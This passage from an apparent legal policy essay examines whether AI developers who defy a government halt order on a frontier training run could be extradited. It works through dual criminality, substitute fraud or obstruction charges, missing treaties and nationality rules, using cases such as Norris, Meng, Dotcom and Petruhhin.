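The European Convention on Extradition has similar rules. It binds most European countries and a few others, including Israel and South Korea, but not the United States. Under Article 2, the offense must carry a maximum sentence of at least a year in prison in both countries. Article 7 allows a country to refuse extradition if its law treats the offense as committed wholly or partly on its territory. If the offense took place outside the requesting country, the country of refuge may also refuse if its own law does not allow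 prosecution for that kind of offense when committed abroad. If South Korea issued a halt order and the suspects moved their run to Switzerland, Swiss authorities could refuse extradition under either part of Article 7.

### A request to Britain for the chief executive

Suppose Congress has passed the Sanders-Casar bill and made it apply to Americans abroad. The chief executive moved to Britain before the halt order and has directed the training run from there ever since. The United States now asks for extradition.

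The chief executive's relevant acts all took place in Britain, so the judge would apply the mirror-image test. The judge would imagine a British chief executive who has moved to the United States and runs a model at an American data center in defiance of a British order. A British court could not convict that person, because Britain has no offense of defying an order to stop training AI. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the power to stop among ten gaps in British AI safeguards. The nearest existing power may be the National Security and Investment Act 2021, under which a person who ignores a government order can go to prison for up to five years. But those orders concern who acquires a company or an asset, not what its owner trains. The judge would therefore have to release the chief executive unless the request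 also described an ordinary crime, such as fraud. American prosecutors charged Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, with fraud in a dispute that was really about sanctions.

Now suppose Parliament has also passed ControlAI's draft. That is unlikely at present, although *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 members of both houses, including 15 former ministers, have asked the prime minister to support Alex Sobel's bill. The draft is still the best available guide to what a British ban might contain.

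The judge could now look for a British offense that fits the facts, such as automating AI research. Defying an emergency direction from the Home Secretary might also fit, if the judge was willing to imagine a British order in place of the American one. But section 38 of ControlAI's draft excludes activities carried out wholly outside the United Kingdom. With the two countries swapped, the whole run takes place in the United States, so the British court would have no jurisdiction over it and the request would fail again.

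The result seems perverse, because the real training run is in Britain and could now break British law. The chief executive might face life imprisonment in Britain and still be safe from extradition to the United States. British prosecutors could bring their own case, and the Home Secretary could order the run to stop. That might satisfy an American government that mainly wanted to end the run, but it would depend on Britain's willingness to act and on its evidence. In El-Khouri's case, British regulators had investigated him before the American request and concluded they could not prosecute.

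Small changes in the facts would help the United States. Suppose the chief executive spent the first month after the halt order in San Francisco, approved the budget there, had the half-trained model copied to a British server, and then left. Prosecutors could limit the request to that month. The judge would treat the acts in San Francisco as if they had taken place in Britain and, under the UK Supreme Court's reading of section 137, would leave anything that really happened in Britain where it was. All the conduct would then be in Britain, where the draft applies, so extradition would be possible. The chief executive's lawyers would reply that the real offense was the later work in Britain. The Supreme Court acknowledged that cases divided between the two countries can be hard to classify, but approving the budget is much more central to the offense than paying a hotel bill.

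The request might also succeed if the chief executive was in Britain throughout but staff at the American headquarters continued to assign the chips and approve each stage. In the mirror image, those staff would be in London, which could be enough to bring the work within section 38.

| Where the work took place | Under present British law | With ControlAI's draft in force |
|---|---|---|
| The chief executive and the whole run were in Britain | Refusal, because there is no matching offense | Refusal, because the draft does not cover work wholly abroad |
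| The chief executive defied the order from the United States before leaving | Refusal | Extradition possible for the acts in the United States |
| The chief executive was in Britain, but much of the work was in the United States | Refusal | Extradition possible |

Parliament could make extradition possible even when the whole run took place in Britain by applying the offenses to British citizens anywhere in the world. An American who defied an American order in Britain would then probably correspond to a British citizen who defied a British order in the United States, who would be committing a crime. This change would not expose the research director or the engineer to an American request, because neither is American and so neither would correspond to a British citizen. To reach them, Britain would have to claim jurisdiction over foreigners abroad, for example when their work threatened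 British security.

### The European Arrest Warrant

European Union members have abolished the dual-criminality check for 32 categories of crime, including terrorism, corruption, fraud, computer-related crime and sabotage. The country that issues the warrant defines the offense under its own law, which must allow a maximum sentence of at least three years. A lawyers' association argued that some of the categories were too vague, but in 2007 the European Court of Justice upheld the list, reasoning that each country's own law defines the offenses precisely and that member states have a high degree of trust in one another.

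A case over the 2022 explosions on the Nord Stream gas pipelines tested how far that trust extends. In August 2025 Italian police arrested a former Ukrainian military officer, whom the court called K. Germany wanted him for sabotage. The appeals court in Bologna approved his surrender but treated the attack as terrorism under Italian law when it decided how to detain him and whether he could attend the hearing in person. On October 15 Italy's Supreme Court annulled the decision. It held that Italian judges had to accept Germany's choice of offense category unless it was a manifest error.

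K.'s lawyer, Canestrini (2025), argues in *(Non-)Extradition in the Nord Stream Case* that this strictness protects suspects too, because a country that receives a suspect on a sabotage charge cannot then try them for terrorism. But the Bologna court again ordered K.'s surrender after a new hearing that he attended, and Germany took custody of him on November 27.

No category on the list clearly covers defying a halt order. "Computer-related crime" is the closest in name, but the phrase suggests hacking and similar offenses, in which the computer is the target or the means of harming someone. A training run on chips the company has lawfully rented is hard to describe that way. Sabotage fits even less well, because the developers have not damaged anything. A German prosecutor could still choose the computer category for a German halt-order offense. Under the *Nord Stream* ruling, an Italian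 court could object only if that choice was a manifest error, which it might well be.

If an EU country copied the two-year maximum sentence that ControlAI proposes for ignoring an emergency direction, the offence would also fall short of the three-year minimum for the exemption. Raising the maximum later would not bring earlier acts within the exemption. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2020, in a case about a Spanish rapper who had gone to Belgium, that the penalty in force at the time of the acts decides whether the exemption applies.

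Even a listed offense does not guarantee surrender. The law that created the European Arrest Warrant allows a country to refuse when the offense took place wholly or partly on its own territory. A country may also refuse when the offense took place outside the issuing country and the refusing country's law would not allow prosecution for such an act abroad. If German developers moved their run to an Italian data center, Italy could refuse on the first ground, provided Italian law had implemented it. A Polish court refused to surrender another Nord Stream suspect two days after the Italian ruling, partly on the ground that Germany had no jurisdiction over an explosion in international waters.

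### A treaty requiring every party to punish the same work

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that could make the parties' laws more alike. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require every party to prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of older models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. A developer could then no longer look for a party that allowed larger runs.

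The draft also requires penalties for restricted research, meaning research that could advance AI toward superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. *Article IX*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, would require each party to penalize researchers and organizations in its own country, and to change its laws if necessary. The penalties would have to be proportionate and severe enough to deter violations. The article does not require prison terms, so a country that imposed only large fines could argue that it had complied, and extradition would remain impossible. The negotiators could solve this by setting a minimum prison term of, say, three years for serious violations.

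Location would be harder to fix, because the draft treaty obliges each party to prevent prohibited work within its own borders and jurisdiction, and Article IX refers to domestic researchers. If Britain complied by banning only work done in Britain, an American request for developers working there would still fail the mirror-image test. The treaty would still help, because Britain itself would have to stop the run and penalize restricted research within its borders.

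Existing treaties contain wording that MIRI could borrow. Under the UN Convention against Corruption, dual criminality is satisfied whenever the conduct is a crime in both countries, whatever each calls it. For extradition between their parties, the 1970 convention on aircraft hijacking and the 1984 convention against torture treat an offense as if it had also taken place in each country required to establish jurisdiction over it. With a similar clause, a training run in Britain by an American company could count as having taken place in the United States too. Parliament would need to put the clause into British law, since British judges would otherwise keep applying section 137 as it stands.

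A note to Article IX goes further, suggesting that countries explore treating the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. Britain can already extradite someone for a crime against humanity committed outside the requesting state without finding that it would punish the same act if it were committed abroad. But this rule applies only if no part of the conduct took place in the United Kingdom. It could help the United States recover a developer who had trained a model in a third country and then fled to London, but not one who had used a British data center.

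None of these changes would bind a country that stayed out of the treaty. Under MIRI's draft, the parties would try to deny such countries AI chips and would have to assist, or at least not impede, reasonable efforts to prevent development there, but the treaty could not make the work a crime under those countries' laws. Developers choosing where to move would have good reason to prefer a country that had not signed, provided they could get enough chips there.

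## Charging fraud or another ordinary crime instead

If Britain has no law against defying a halt order, American prosecutors can look for something else the suspects did that is a crime in both countries. People who carry on with forbidden work often lie about it, destroy records or buy equipment illegally. An extradition request based on one of those acts can succeed even if the forbidden work was legal in Britain.

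### Meng Wanzhou's lie to a bank

Canadian police arrested Meng, Huawei's chief financial officer, in December 2018 as she passed through Vancouver. The United States wanted to try her over a meeting with an HSBC executive at a Hong Kong restaurant in August 2013. News reports had linked Huawei to Skycom, a company doing business in Iran, and HSBC, Huawei's bank, wanted an explanation. The United States alleged that Meng told the executive Huawei had sold its shares in Skycom and was now only a business partner, when it still controlled the company. It also alleged that HSBC relied on her assurances when it decided to keep Huawei as a customer.

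The lie was dangerous to HSBC because of American sanctions. The bank had broken them before, and in 2012 it had agreed to pay well over $1 billion and not to break them again. Canada had repealed most of its own sanctions on Iran, so a bank in Canada would have faced no penalty for dealing with Skycom. Meng's lawyers argued that the same conduct in Canada could not have caused anyone a loss and was therefore not fraud.

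In *United States v. Meng* (2020), Associate Chief Justice Heather Holmes of the Supreme Court of British Columbia explained that fraud in Canada requires a dishonest act and a resulting loss, or a real risk of one. Canadian government lawyers, who argued the American case, made two arguments that such a risk existed. The first argument, which did not rely on the sanctions, was that Meng had deprived HSBC of facts it needed to assess a customer. Holmes rejected it because a lie is not fraud unless it is connected to a possible loss, and every risk described in the American papers came from the sanctions.

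Holmes accepted the second argument, that a Canadian court could treat the sanctions as part of the background to what Meng did. She relied partly on a 1905 case about a false oath sworn in California before an official who had no authority in Canada. The judge in that case imagined the accused moving to Canada along with the California institutions and laws that gave the oath its force, but without the law that defined the crime. Ontario courts later took the same approach to a man accused of evading German taxes, holding that the German definition of income could count as background. Holmes added that Canada could already prosecute someone whose lies in Canada exposed an American bank to American penalties.

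Under this reasoning, a court can use American law to explain why a lie put somebody at risk, but not to make the conduct a crime. The ruling would therefore help prosecutors against a developer who lied about a training run, but not against one who merely carried one out.

Lawyers disagreed about the decision. Gary Botting, a Vancouver extradition lawyer quoted by Darpan Magazine, called it a "hybrid" because it imported some foreign law but not all. In *Extraditing the Individual in the Meng Wanzhou Decision*, Silver (2020) found the decision consistent with other Canadian criminal law, but objected that the judge had treated dual criminality as merely a statutory condition and had not weighed Meng's rights.

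Meng's lawyers also warned that Canada might help enforce foreign laws it found repugnant, such as laws on slavery. Holmes replied that economic sanctions were not offensive in that way, and that Canada's justice minister must refuse any surrender that would be "unjust or oppressive". A developer in Canada could ask the minister to refuse surrender on that ground. Britain's Home Secretary has no general power to refuse extradition for such reasons.

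No higher court reviewed the ruling, and Holmes never decided whether the evidence against Meng was sufficient. In September 2021 American prosecutors agreed to defer the charges, Meng admitted in an agreed statement of facts that she had misled HSBC, and the United States withdrew its extradition request.

### Ian Norris's false script

Ian Norris, the former head of the manufacturer Morgan Crucible, defeated the price-fixing charge, but American prosecutors had also charged him with obstructing their investigation. Norris argued that he could not be extradited for obstructing an inquiry into something that was legal in Britain. The House of Lords disagreed because obstructing an equivalent investigation by the appropriate British body would have been a crime, as WilmerHale's *Destruction of Documents May Constitute Grounds for Extradition to United States* (2008) explains.

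The UK Supreme Court's *Norris v Government of United States of America* (2010) describes allegations that Norris set up a task force to remove, hide or destroy records of price fixing. He also allegedly had subordinates write false summaries of meetings with competitors, to use as a script if investigators questioned them, and arranged for employees who seemed likely to crack under questioning to retire or become consultants. His lawyer said that the Lords had removed the main part of the case. Lord Phillips answered that plenty of it remained, and the court allowed the extradition. An American jury convicted Norris of conspiring to obstruct justice, and the judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison.

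The same request might be harder to grant now. Norris did much of this in England, and since *El-Khouri* a British judge would have to apply the mirror-image test to those acts, considering whether Britain could prosecute someone who obstructed a British investigation from the United States.

### Kim Dotcom's thirteen charges

Kim Dotcom founded Megaupload, a file-sharing business that American prosecutors say he designed to profit from pirated films, games and music. They asked New Zealand to extradite him on charges of racketeering, wire fraud (fraud by electronic communication) and money laundering, as well as copyright infringement. Each wire fraud charge carries up to 20 years in prison, compared with five for each copyright charge.

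The request to extradite Dotcom succeeded in New Zealand's High Court because it described the same business as more than one kind of crime. In 2017 the court agreed with Dotcom that the country's Copyright Act did not make this kind of online sharing a crime, but it found that he could still be extradited because the conduct matched dishonesty offenses in the Crimes Act.

In *Mathias Ortmann and Others v United States of America and Another* (2020), the Supreme Court of New Zealand held that the United States had to show dual criminality, and compared each charge with New Zealand law. Contrary to the High Court's ruling, it found that the copyright charges matched an offense of knowingly dealing with infringing copies. All the charges except money laundering also matched offenses in the Crimes Act, which could apply to copyright infringement because the Copyright Act was not a complete code.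 The court found no match for the money-laundering charge and discharged Dotcom on it.

The justice minister ordered Kim Dotcom's surrender on the other twelve charges in August 2024. The Court of Appeal of New Zealand's *Dotcom v Minister of Justice* (2026) dismissed his latest challenge on July 1. He then applied to the Supreme Court for permission to appeal, according to the Courts of New Zealand's *Kim Dotcom v Minister of Justice and Commissioner of Police* (2026).

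Three of Dotcom's colleagues made plea bargains. Andrus Nomm agreed to go to the United States, where he pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day. Mathias Ortmann and Bram van der Kolk pleaded guilty in New Zealand to offenses including conspiring to cause loss by deception, and were each sentenced to about two and a half years. They also handed over their computers and promised to help prosecute Dotcom. An engineer charged with fraud over a training run might make a similar bargain.

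### Lying to a regulator or destroying records

Suppose the chief executive tells the US government in writing that the training run has stopped. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about something important to its work carries up to five years in prison. Prosecutors would need the statement, chip logs or electricity records showing that the run continued, and messages proving that the chief executive knew. They could also charge the research director if the director had supplied false figures for the statement. They probably could not charge the engineer, who told the government nothing.

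Britain has no general offense of lying to officials, but under the Perjury Act 1911, a false statement in a report required by an Act of Parliament carries up to two years in prison. A British judge who followed the 1905 Canadian case, as the Lords did in *Norris*, could treat an American duty to report on training runs as background. This approach would not cover a false statement the company volunteered in a press release.

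All three suspects could be charged with destroying records. If the engineer deleted the logs, prosecutors could prove it from backup copies, account records and the order to delete them. They would also have to show that the engineer knew about the investigation and meant to hinder it. *Norris* would support extradition most clearly if the FBI was investigating a crime, since the British police do equivalent work. It would help less if the suspects had misled inspectors from a new AI department, because Britain has no similar body.

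### Deceiving a cloud provider

A company that rents chips from a provider might conceal a large training run by describing it as ordinary customer traffic or splitting it among several accounts. If the provider is American and faces penalties for hosting a forbidden run, the case looks much like Meng's, because a customer's lie has exposed a business to punishment under American law.

Prosecutors would need the contract, the false description of the work and usage data showing what the chips were actually used for. They would also want a witness from the provider to explain what penalties it risked. Without that risk the charge could fail, because a customer who pays the full price has not obviously caused the provider a loss. English law does not require an actual loss, but the person lying must intend to gain money or property, or to make someone else lose it or risk losing it.

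The provider's location could also decide the case. English courts can try a fraud committed from abroad if an essential part of it, such as the arrival of a false message, takes place in England or Wales. The request could therefore pass the mirror-image test if the chief executive emailed a false description from London to a provider in Seattle. It would probably fail if the chief executive deceived a British provider entirely within Britain, because the mirror-image fraud would take place entirely in the United States.

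This charge fits whoever negotiated the contract, most likely the chief executive or the research director. It could also apply to the engineer if the engineer disguised the work knowing the provider would otherwise have refused it.

### Smuggling chips

American prosecutors already bring criminal charges over AI chips. The Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes three people accused of trying to get millions of dollars' worth of controlled chips from a California company and planning to send them to China through Thailand. These are allegations, and the case did not involve a halt order.

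To bring a similar charge against the developers, prosecutors would need purchase orders, shipping papers and export-license records, along with proof that the suspects knew where the chips were going and that the shipment was illegal. The charge could apply to the engineer if the engineer had ordered the hardware, and to the chief executive if the chief executive had approved the purchase. The case against a research director who merely used the chips after they arrived would be much weaker.

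Shipping chips openly to Britain is not smuggling if they need no license to go there. A company would have more reason to smuggle chips into a country such as China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. A smuggling charge would be most useful against someone who had helped supply a run in China and later traveled to a country that restricts the same exports. If the buyers had also lied to the American seller about the chips' destination, prosecutors could add a fraud charge so that the case would not depend entirely on the two countries' lists of controlled goods.

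### Stealing model weights

Copying a model's weights is not theft if their owner agrees to it. In the example, the company itself continues the run, so none of the three suspects would be stealing by moving its half-trained model to Britain. A theft charge would fit if the board had decided to obey the halt order and one of the suspects had taken the weights anyway, and even the chief executive could then be guilty.

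Prosecutors would have to prove who owned the weights, who had permission to copy them and what the board had decided. Download logs would be the best evidence against the engineer, whose job might require access to the files without allowing the engineer to take them abroad. The research director might be liable for asking the engineer for a copy, or for using one knowing where it came from.

American law punishes the theft of trade secrets with up to ten years in prison, but English law does not treat confidential information as property that can be stolen. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it. Prosecutors would do better to describe unauthorized access to a computer, which is a crime in Britain, or fraud by someone who abused a position of trust.

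### Developers who don't lie

All these charges require the suspects to have done something besides train a model. A chief executive who publicly rejects the halt order, tells the cloud provider exactly what the chips will do and keeps complete records may have committed no ordinary crime. The Lords held in *Norris* that price fixing could have supported extradition only with aggravating features. The Times' *Norris v Government of the United States of America* (2008) gives dishonesty and deception as examples, and WilmerHale adds violence, intimidation and inducing someone to break a contract. Open defiance involves none of these. People who thought the order was wrong and wanted others to join them might defy it openly.

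### A trial limited to the substitute charge

If Britain surrendered the chief executive for fraud, the rule of specialty would prevent the United States from adding a charge of defying the halt order unless Britain consented. The Home Secretary can consent only if the added offense would itself have justified extradition. For a similar reason, American prosecutors cannot pursue the money-laundering charge against Dotcom, even if they secure his extradition on the other twelve charges.

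The forbidden work could still come up at trial, because a jury would need to hear about the halt order to understand why the lie was important. The work could also affect the sentence. The UK Supreme Court expected Norris to receive 21 to 27 months if convicted, but noted that the sentence might be significantly longer to reflect the seriousness of what he had tried to conceal. Specialty also does not protect anyone who commits a new offense after being handed over. A chief executive who kept directing the run by phone from New York could face a halt-order charge for those calls.

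### The appearance of a pretext

Suspects can argue that the fraud charge is a pretext. Meng's lawyers called the charge against her artificial, saying that the United States could have no real interest in what a Chinese citizen told a foreign bank in Hong Kong. They also asked the court to halt the case as an abuse of process, partly because President Trump had said he might intervene if it would help him get a trade deal with China. The Attorney General of Canada (2021) replied that halting a case is "the most drastic remedy a criminal court can order" and is rarely justified. The case ended before the judge ruled.

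The New Zealand police charged Dotcom's colleagues but refused to charge him. Dotcom said they wanted to appease the United States and make an example of him. According to the New Zealand Law Society's *Courts roundup 2 July* (2026), the Court of Appeal found that the police had proper reasons to refuse, because his colleagues had pleaded guilty and offered help, and much of the evidence was in the United States.

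These cases suggest that a court will usually accept a substitute charge if the evidence for it is sound. American officials could still weaken their extradition request by announcing that they had brought a minor fraud charge only to stop a training run.

### Whether any conviction will do

If a government's aim is to take a research director away from a project, it might not care which crime leads to the conviction, because 18 months in prison for obstruction would keep the director away as long as 18 months for defying a halt order. The loss could be serious for a project that depended on the director's knowledge. An American court can also restrict a person's occupation for a time after prison if the job is closely related to the crime and the restriction is needed to protect the public.

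That restriction would work best against the chief executive, who as an American citizen could stay in the United States under supervision. The government would normally deport the research director and the engineer after their sentences, and they could then go back to AI work abroad. A fraud conviction would also do little to deter other developers from training forbidden models, because their lawyers could advise them to carry on but avoid lying about it.

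## Missing treaties and countries that do not surrender their own citizens

A well-chosen charge is of little use if the suspects are in a country that has no extradition treaty with the United States or refuses to surrender its own citizens. Neither problem arises in the running example, because Britain has a treaty with the United States and surrenders British citizens. Developers who took legal advice before moving would probably avoid Britain for that reason.

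### Where the treaties and the chips are

Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up there and about 10% in China. The United States Code's *Scope and limitation of chapter* (2022) lists extradition treaties with many of the other countries that have large data centers or plan to build them, including Canada, Britain, Japan, South Korea, India, Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil.

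The list does not include China, Taiwan, Indonesia, Vietnam or any of the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman). Hong Kong is on it, but the United States suspended their extradition agreement in August 2020.

China has the most computing power of these places, but an American company would struggle to move there. US export controls restrict the chips it could take, and the Chinese government would want a say in the work. Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips but runs relatively few of them. It relies on American military support, so its government would have strong reasons to help Washington in some way other than extradition.

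The Gulf is the more likely refuge. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts the total capacity of gigawatt-scale data centers announced in six countries outside the United States, China and Europe at almost 24 gigawatts. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia account for 8.5 gigawatts, more than a third. The other four countries, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, all have extradition treaties with the United States.

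Announced projects are often late or never finished. The largest of these, a 5-gigawatt Emirati project, was planned for a single campus in Abu Dhabi. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that officials began planning to spread it over several sites after Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the country in March. The first 200 megawatts were still due to start running in 2026.

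Even that first part would provide enough computing power to break a halt order. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and networking, 200 megawatts could run about 140,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which are no longer its newest. At 40% of their top speed, they would reach 10^25 operations, the threshold in the Sanders-Casar bill, in about two days. A training run a hundred times larger would take nearly seven months.

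The United States would have other ways to put pressure on the Emirati government. The project depends on Nvidia's chips, and OpenAI, Oracle and Cisco are partners in it. The Emirates also agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology. The government might therefore not want to risk its chip supply to shelter a few developers. But that would be a policy decision, since no treaty obliges it to act.

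The suspects also do not have to live near the chips. A chief executive in Abu Dhabi could direct a run in Malaysia over the internet. Malaysia has an extradition treaty with the United States, but that would not help American prosecutors if everyone they wanted was in the Emirates.

### Surrender without a treaty

Emirati and Chinese law both allow extradition without a treaty if the requesting state promises to do the same in return. The United States would have difficulty making that promise, because the United States Code allows surrender without a treaty only for people who have committed violent crimes against Americans abroad and are not American citizens, nationals or permanent residents. An AI developer who had fled from Abu Dhabi to California would not qualify. American diplomats could not honestly offer to return such a person, and would have to persuade the other government to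 accept something else.

British law is more flexible because it lets the Home Secretary agree to a one-off "special extradition arrangement" with a country that has no general arrangement with Britain, as Legal Cheek explains in connection with Hong Kong. In 2013 Britain made one with Taiwan for Zain Dean, a British businessman whom a Taiwanese court had convicted of killing a man while driving drunk. Dean fought the request in the Scottish courts for years and eventually avoided extradition, so extradition under such an arrangement can take as long as under a treaty.

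Other kinds of agreement do not make up for a missing extradition treaty. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States and United Arab Emirates Sign Bilateral Agreement Enhancing Law Enforcement* announces a mutual legal assistance treaty, under which each country helps the other's investigations and shares evidence. Prosecutors could use it to request chip logs or bank records from Abu Dhabi, but not to request the chief executive's extradition.

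The two governments could negotiate an extradition treaty. Ireland signed one with the Emirates after two years of closer cooperation against organized crime, according to the Government of Ireland's *Minister Helen McEntee signs landmark treaties with UAE on extradition*. New extradition treaties usually cover earlier crimes too, because they change the procedure for returning suspects and do not create new offenses. A treaty signed after a training run had started could still apply to it. But an American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which often takes years.

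An international agreement on AI could make up for missing extradition treaties between many countries at once. Britain's *Extradition Act 2003 (Parties to International Conventions) Order 2005* (2005) allows extradition to some countries with which Britain has no general arrangement, but only for conduct covered by a particular international convention. If a treaty banning large training runs let its members use it as a legal basis for extradition, it might allow extradition between countries that would never sign a general extradition treaty with each other. The United States might still need to change its law before it could surrender anyone on that basis.

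### Halt orders from Britain or China

Other requesting states have different gaps. Britain has extradition treaties with the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait, according to the Home Office's *Mutual legal assistance and extradition* (2026), a treaty list updated in June. It has none with China, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, and its agreement with Hong Kong is suspended. The list covers only bilateral treaties. *Extradition processes and review* (2023) describes Britain's other arrangements, through the European Convention on Extradition and a Commonwealth scheme. These add South Korea, Canada and Malaysia, among others, but not Japan.

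China has extradition treaties with the Emirates, France, Italy and South Korea, but not with the United States, Britain, Canada or Japan. If China ordered a halt, a Chinese developer who defied it would be safer from extradition in San Francisco than in Abu Dhabi. An American defying a United States order would be safer in Abu Dhabi. The best refuge therefore depends on which country issued the order. If the United States, Britain and China issued one jointly, developers would have fewer refuges, because they would need a country that has no extradition treaty with any of the three.

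### Why countries protect their own citizens

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that many countries will not extradite their own citizens, or will do so only on a limited basis, even where a treaty exists. Governments argue that a state owes its citizens protection and should not send them to a foreign court where they may not speak the language, may have no family nearby and may face prejudice.

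The rule also reflects a difference between legal traditions. Civil-law countries such as Germany, France and Brazil have long claimed the power to try their citizens for crimes committed anywhere, so they could refuse extradition and still punish the offender at home. English law traditionally dealt with crimes committed on English soil, with a few exceptions such as murder, so an Englishman who robbed a bank in Paris would have gone free if England had refused to surrender him.

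Some countries' constitutions bar the extradition of citizens, with no exceptions for ordinary crimes. In others, the government may choose whether to surrender a citizen, or will do so only if the requesting state promises to send them back to serve their sentence at home.

| Country | Extradition treaty with the United States | Surrender of its own citizens to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Yes | No; the constitution allows surrender only to EU members and international courts |
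| France | Yes | No, if the person was French at the time of the offense |
| Brazil | Yes | No, with exceptions for naturalized citizens |
| China | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | No | No, under the constitution |
| Japan | Yes | The government may choose |
| Israel | Yes | Yes, but a person who lived in Israel at the time of the offense must be allowed to return to serve the sentence |
| Britain | Yes | Yes |
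| Canada | Yes | Yes |

Israel adopted its present rule after the murder case of Samuel Sheinbein, a Maryland teenager who fled there in 1997 after American police linked him to a killing. He had never lived in Israel, but his father was born in what became Israel, and in 1999 the Israeli Supreme Court held that Sheinbein was a citizen whom Israel could not extradite. An Israeli court sentenced him to 24 years in prison. Parliament then changed the law so that citizens living elsewhere could no longer use Israel as a refuge. A research director who had lived in Tel Aviv throughout the training run could still face trial in the United States, but could serve the sentence in Israel.

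Canada's constitution gives citizens the right to remain in the country. In *United States of America v. Cotroni* (1989), the Supreme Court of Canada held that extradition limits this right but is a reasonable way to fight crime. American prosecutors had accused Frank Cotroni of conspiring to distribute heroin in the United States, though everything he personally did took place in Canada. The court allowed his surrender even though Canada could have tried him itself. A Canadian research director who ran a forbidden model from Toronto would have the same difficulty using citizenship to block extradition, though the request would still have to satisfy dual criminality.

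The United States surrenders its own citizens even to countries that do not surrender theirs. In *Charlton v. Kelly* (1913), the Supreme Court allowed the extradition to Italy of an American accused of killing his wife at Lake Como. Italy refused to surrender Italians to the United States, but the court held that this did not release the United States from its own obligations under the treaty. In 2021, the United States extradited two Americans to Japan for helping Carlos Ghosn, the former chairman of Nissan, flee the country before his trial.

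### Second passports and new ones

Ghosn shows how much a second or third nationality can help someone avoid extradition. He is a citizen of Lebanon, France and Brazil. He flew to Lebanon in December 2019, and its government refused to return him to Japan, where he faced charges of financial misconduct that he denies. A French minister said at the time that France would not extradite him either.

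A country that does not extradite its own citizens usually refuses to extradite dual citizens too, even when their other citizenship is that of the requesting state. If the chief executive were both American and German, Germany could not surrender them to the United States. American prosecutors could still use the chief executive's US citizenship to help establish jurisdiction, but they could not hold a trial while the accused stayed in Germany.

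Chinese law, by contrast, does not recognize dual nationality. A researcher who was born in China, settled in California and became an American citizen has normally lost Chinese citizenship, and with it the protection against extradition. This would do little to help the United States if the researcher returned to Beijing, because the two countries have no extradition treaty. But it could be important to a government that does have a treaty with China, such as France, if it issued its own halt order.

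Citizenship can also be lost in the middle of a case. Claudia Hoerig, who was born in Brazil, became an American citizen in 1999 and returned to Brazil in 2007 after her American husband was shot dead in Ohio. Brazilian law at the time took citizenship away from people who voluntarily acquired another, with some exceptions. Brazil's Supreme Court held in 2016 that she was no longer Brazilian, and the government sent her to Ohio in 2018, where a jury convicted her of murder. Brazil amended its constitution in 2023 so that people no longer lose their citizenship by acquiring another. A Brazilian engineer who became an American today would still be protected from extradition as a Brazilian citizen.

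A suspect might instead try to acquire a new nationality after the halt order. Whether this works depends on the date the country of refuge uses to determine citizenship. France uses the date of the offense, so citizenship acquired later would not help. Brazil can surrender a naturalized citizen for an ordinary crime committed before naturalization. Taiwan protects people who were citizens before the extradition request arrived. The European Convention on Extradition uses the date of the extradition decision, which gives the suspect more time.

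These rules are easier to apply to a robbery than to a training run that lasts for months. If the research director became a Brazilian citizen halfway through the run, Brazil could surrender the director for acts committed in the first half but not the second. Prosecutors would have to show which decisions the director had made before becoming a citizen.

The United Arab Emirates could offer a new passport quickly. Since 2021 its government has been able to grant citizenship to selected investors, scientists and other skilled people, who may keep their previous nationality. Few foreigners get it, but if the government wanted a leading AI company to stay, it could give passports to the handful of people it needed most and then tell Washington that the UAE constitution forbade their surrender.

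### EU citizens in another member state

Most European Union countries that protect their own citizens from extradition to the United States do not automatically protect citizens of other member states. Germany would not extradite a German engineer working in Berlin, but it might extradite an Italian colleague. Suspects have argued that this difference violates EU law, which forbids discrimination against citizens who have moved from one member state to another.

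The European Court of Justice considered the argument in *Petruhhin* (2016). Latvian police had arrested Aleksei Petruhhin, an Estonian, at the request of Russia, which accused him of attempted drug trafficking. Latvia would not have surrendered a Latvian. The court held that Latvia did not have to give Petruhhin the same protection, since he might then escape punishment. But before extraditing him, Latvia had to tell Estonia about the request, so that Estonia could issue a European Arrest Warrant and prosecute him.

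*Pisciotti* (2018) applied the same rule to Romano Pisciotti, an Italian businessman who had worked for a maker of marine hose, which carries oil between tankers and storage. American prosecutors accused him of helping to rig bids. German police arrested him in 2013 while he was changing planes in Frankfurt, and Germany extradited him to the United States the following year. He pleaded guilty and received a two-year sentence. He then sued Germany for damages, arguing that it would not have extradited a German. The European Court of Justice ruled that Germany could treat its own citizens differently as long as it had given Italy the chance to request his surrender first. Italy had known about the case but had not issued a warrant.

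A suspect who changed nationality late can still benefit from the rule. In a 2020 case about a Ukrainian who became Romanian after moving to Germany, the court held that Germany still had to inform Romania of Ukraine's extradition request, but did not have to wait indefinitely for an answer.

In a halt-order case, this right might have little effect. Suppose the engineer is French, works at a data center in Italy, and is wanted by the United States. Italy would have to inform France. But France could issue a warrant only if it could prosecute the engineer for the same acts, and training an AI model in defiance of an order is not a crime there. If Italy had made it a crime, Italy could surrender the engineer to the United States, so the engineer would have been safer in France.

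Since leaving the European Union, Britain can no longer obtain the extradition of some EU citizens. The agreement that replaced the European Arrest Warrant lets each country refuse to surrender its own nationals, and Germany and France, among others, have chosen to do so. If a German defied a British halt order and went home to Munich, Germany would not extradite them to Britain.

### The Volkswagen prosecutions

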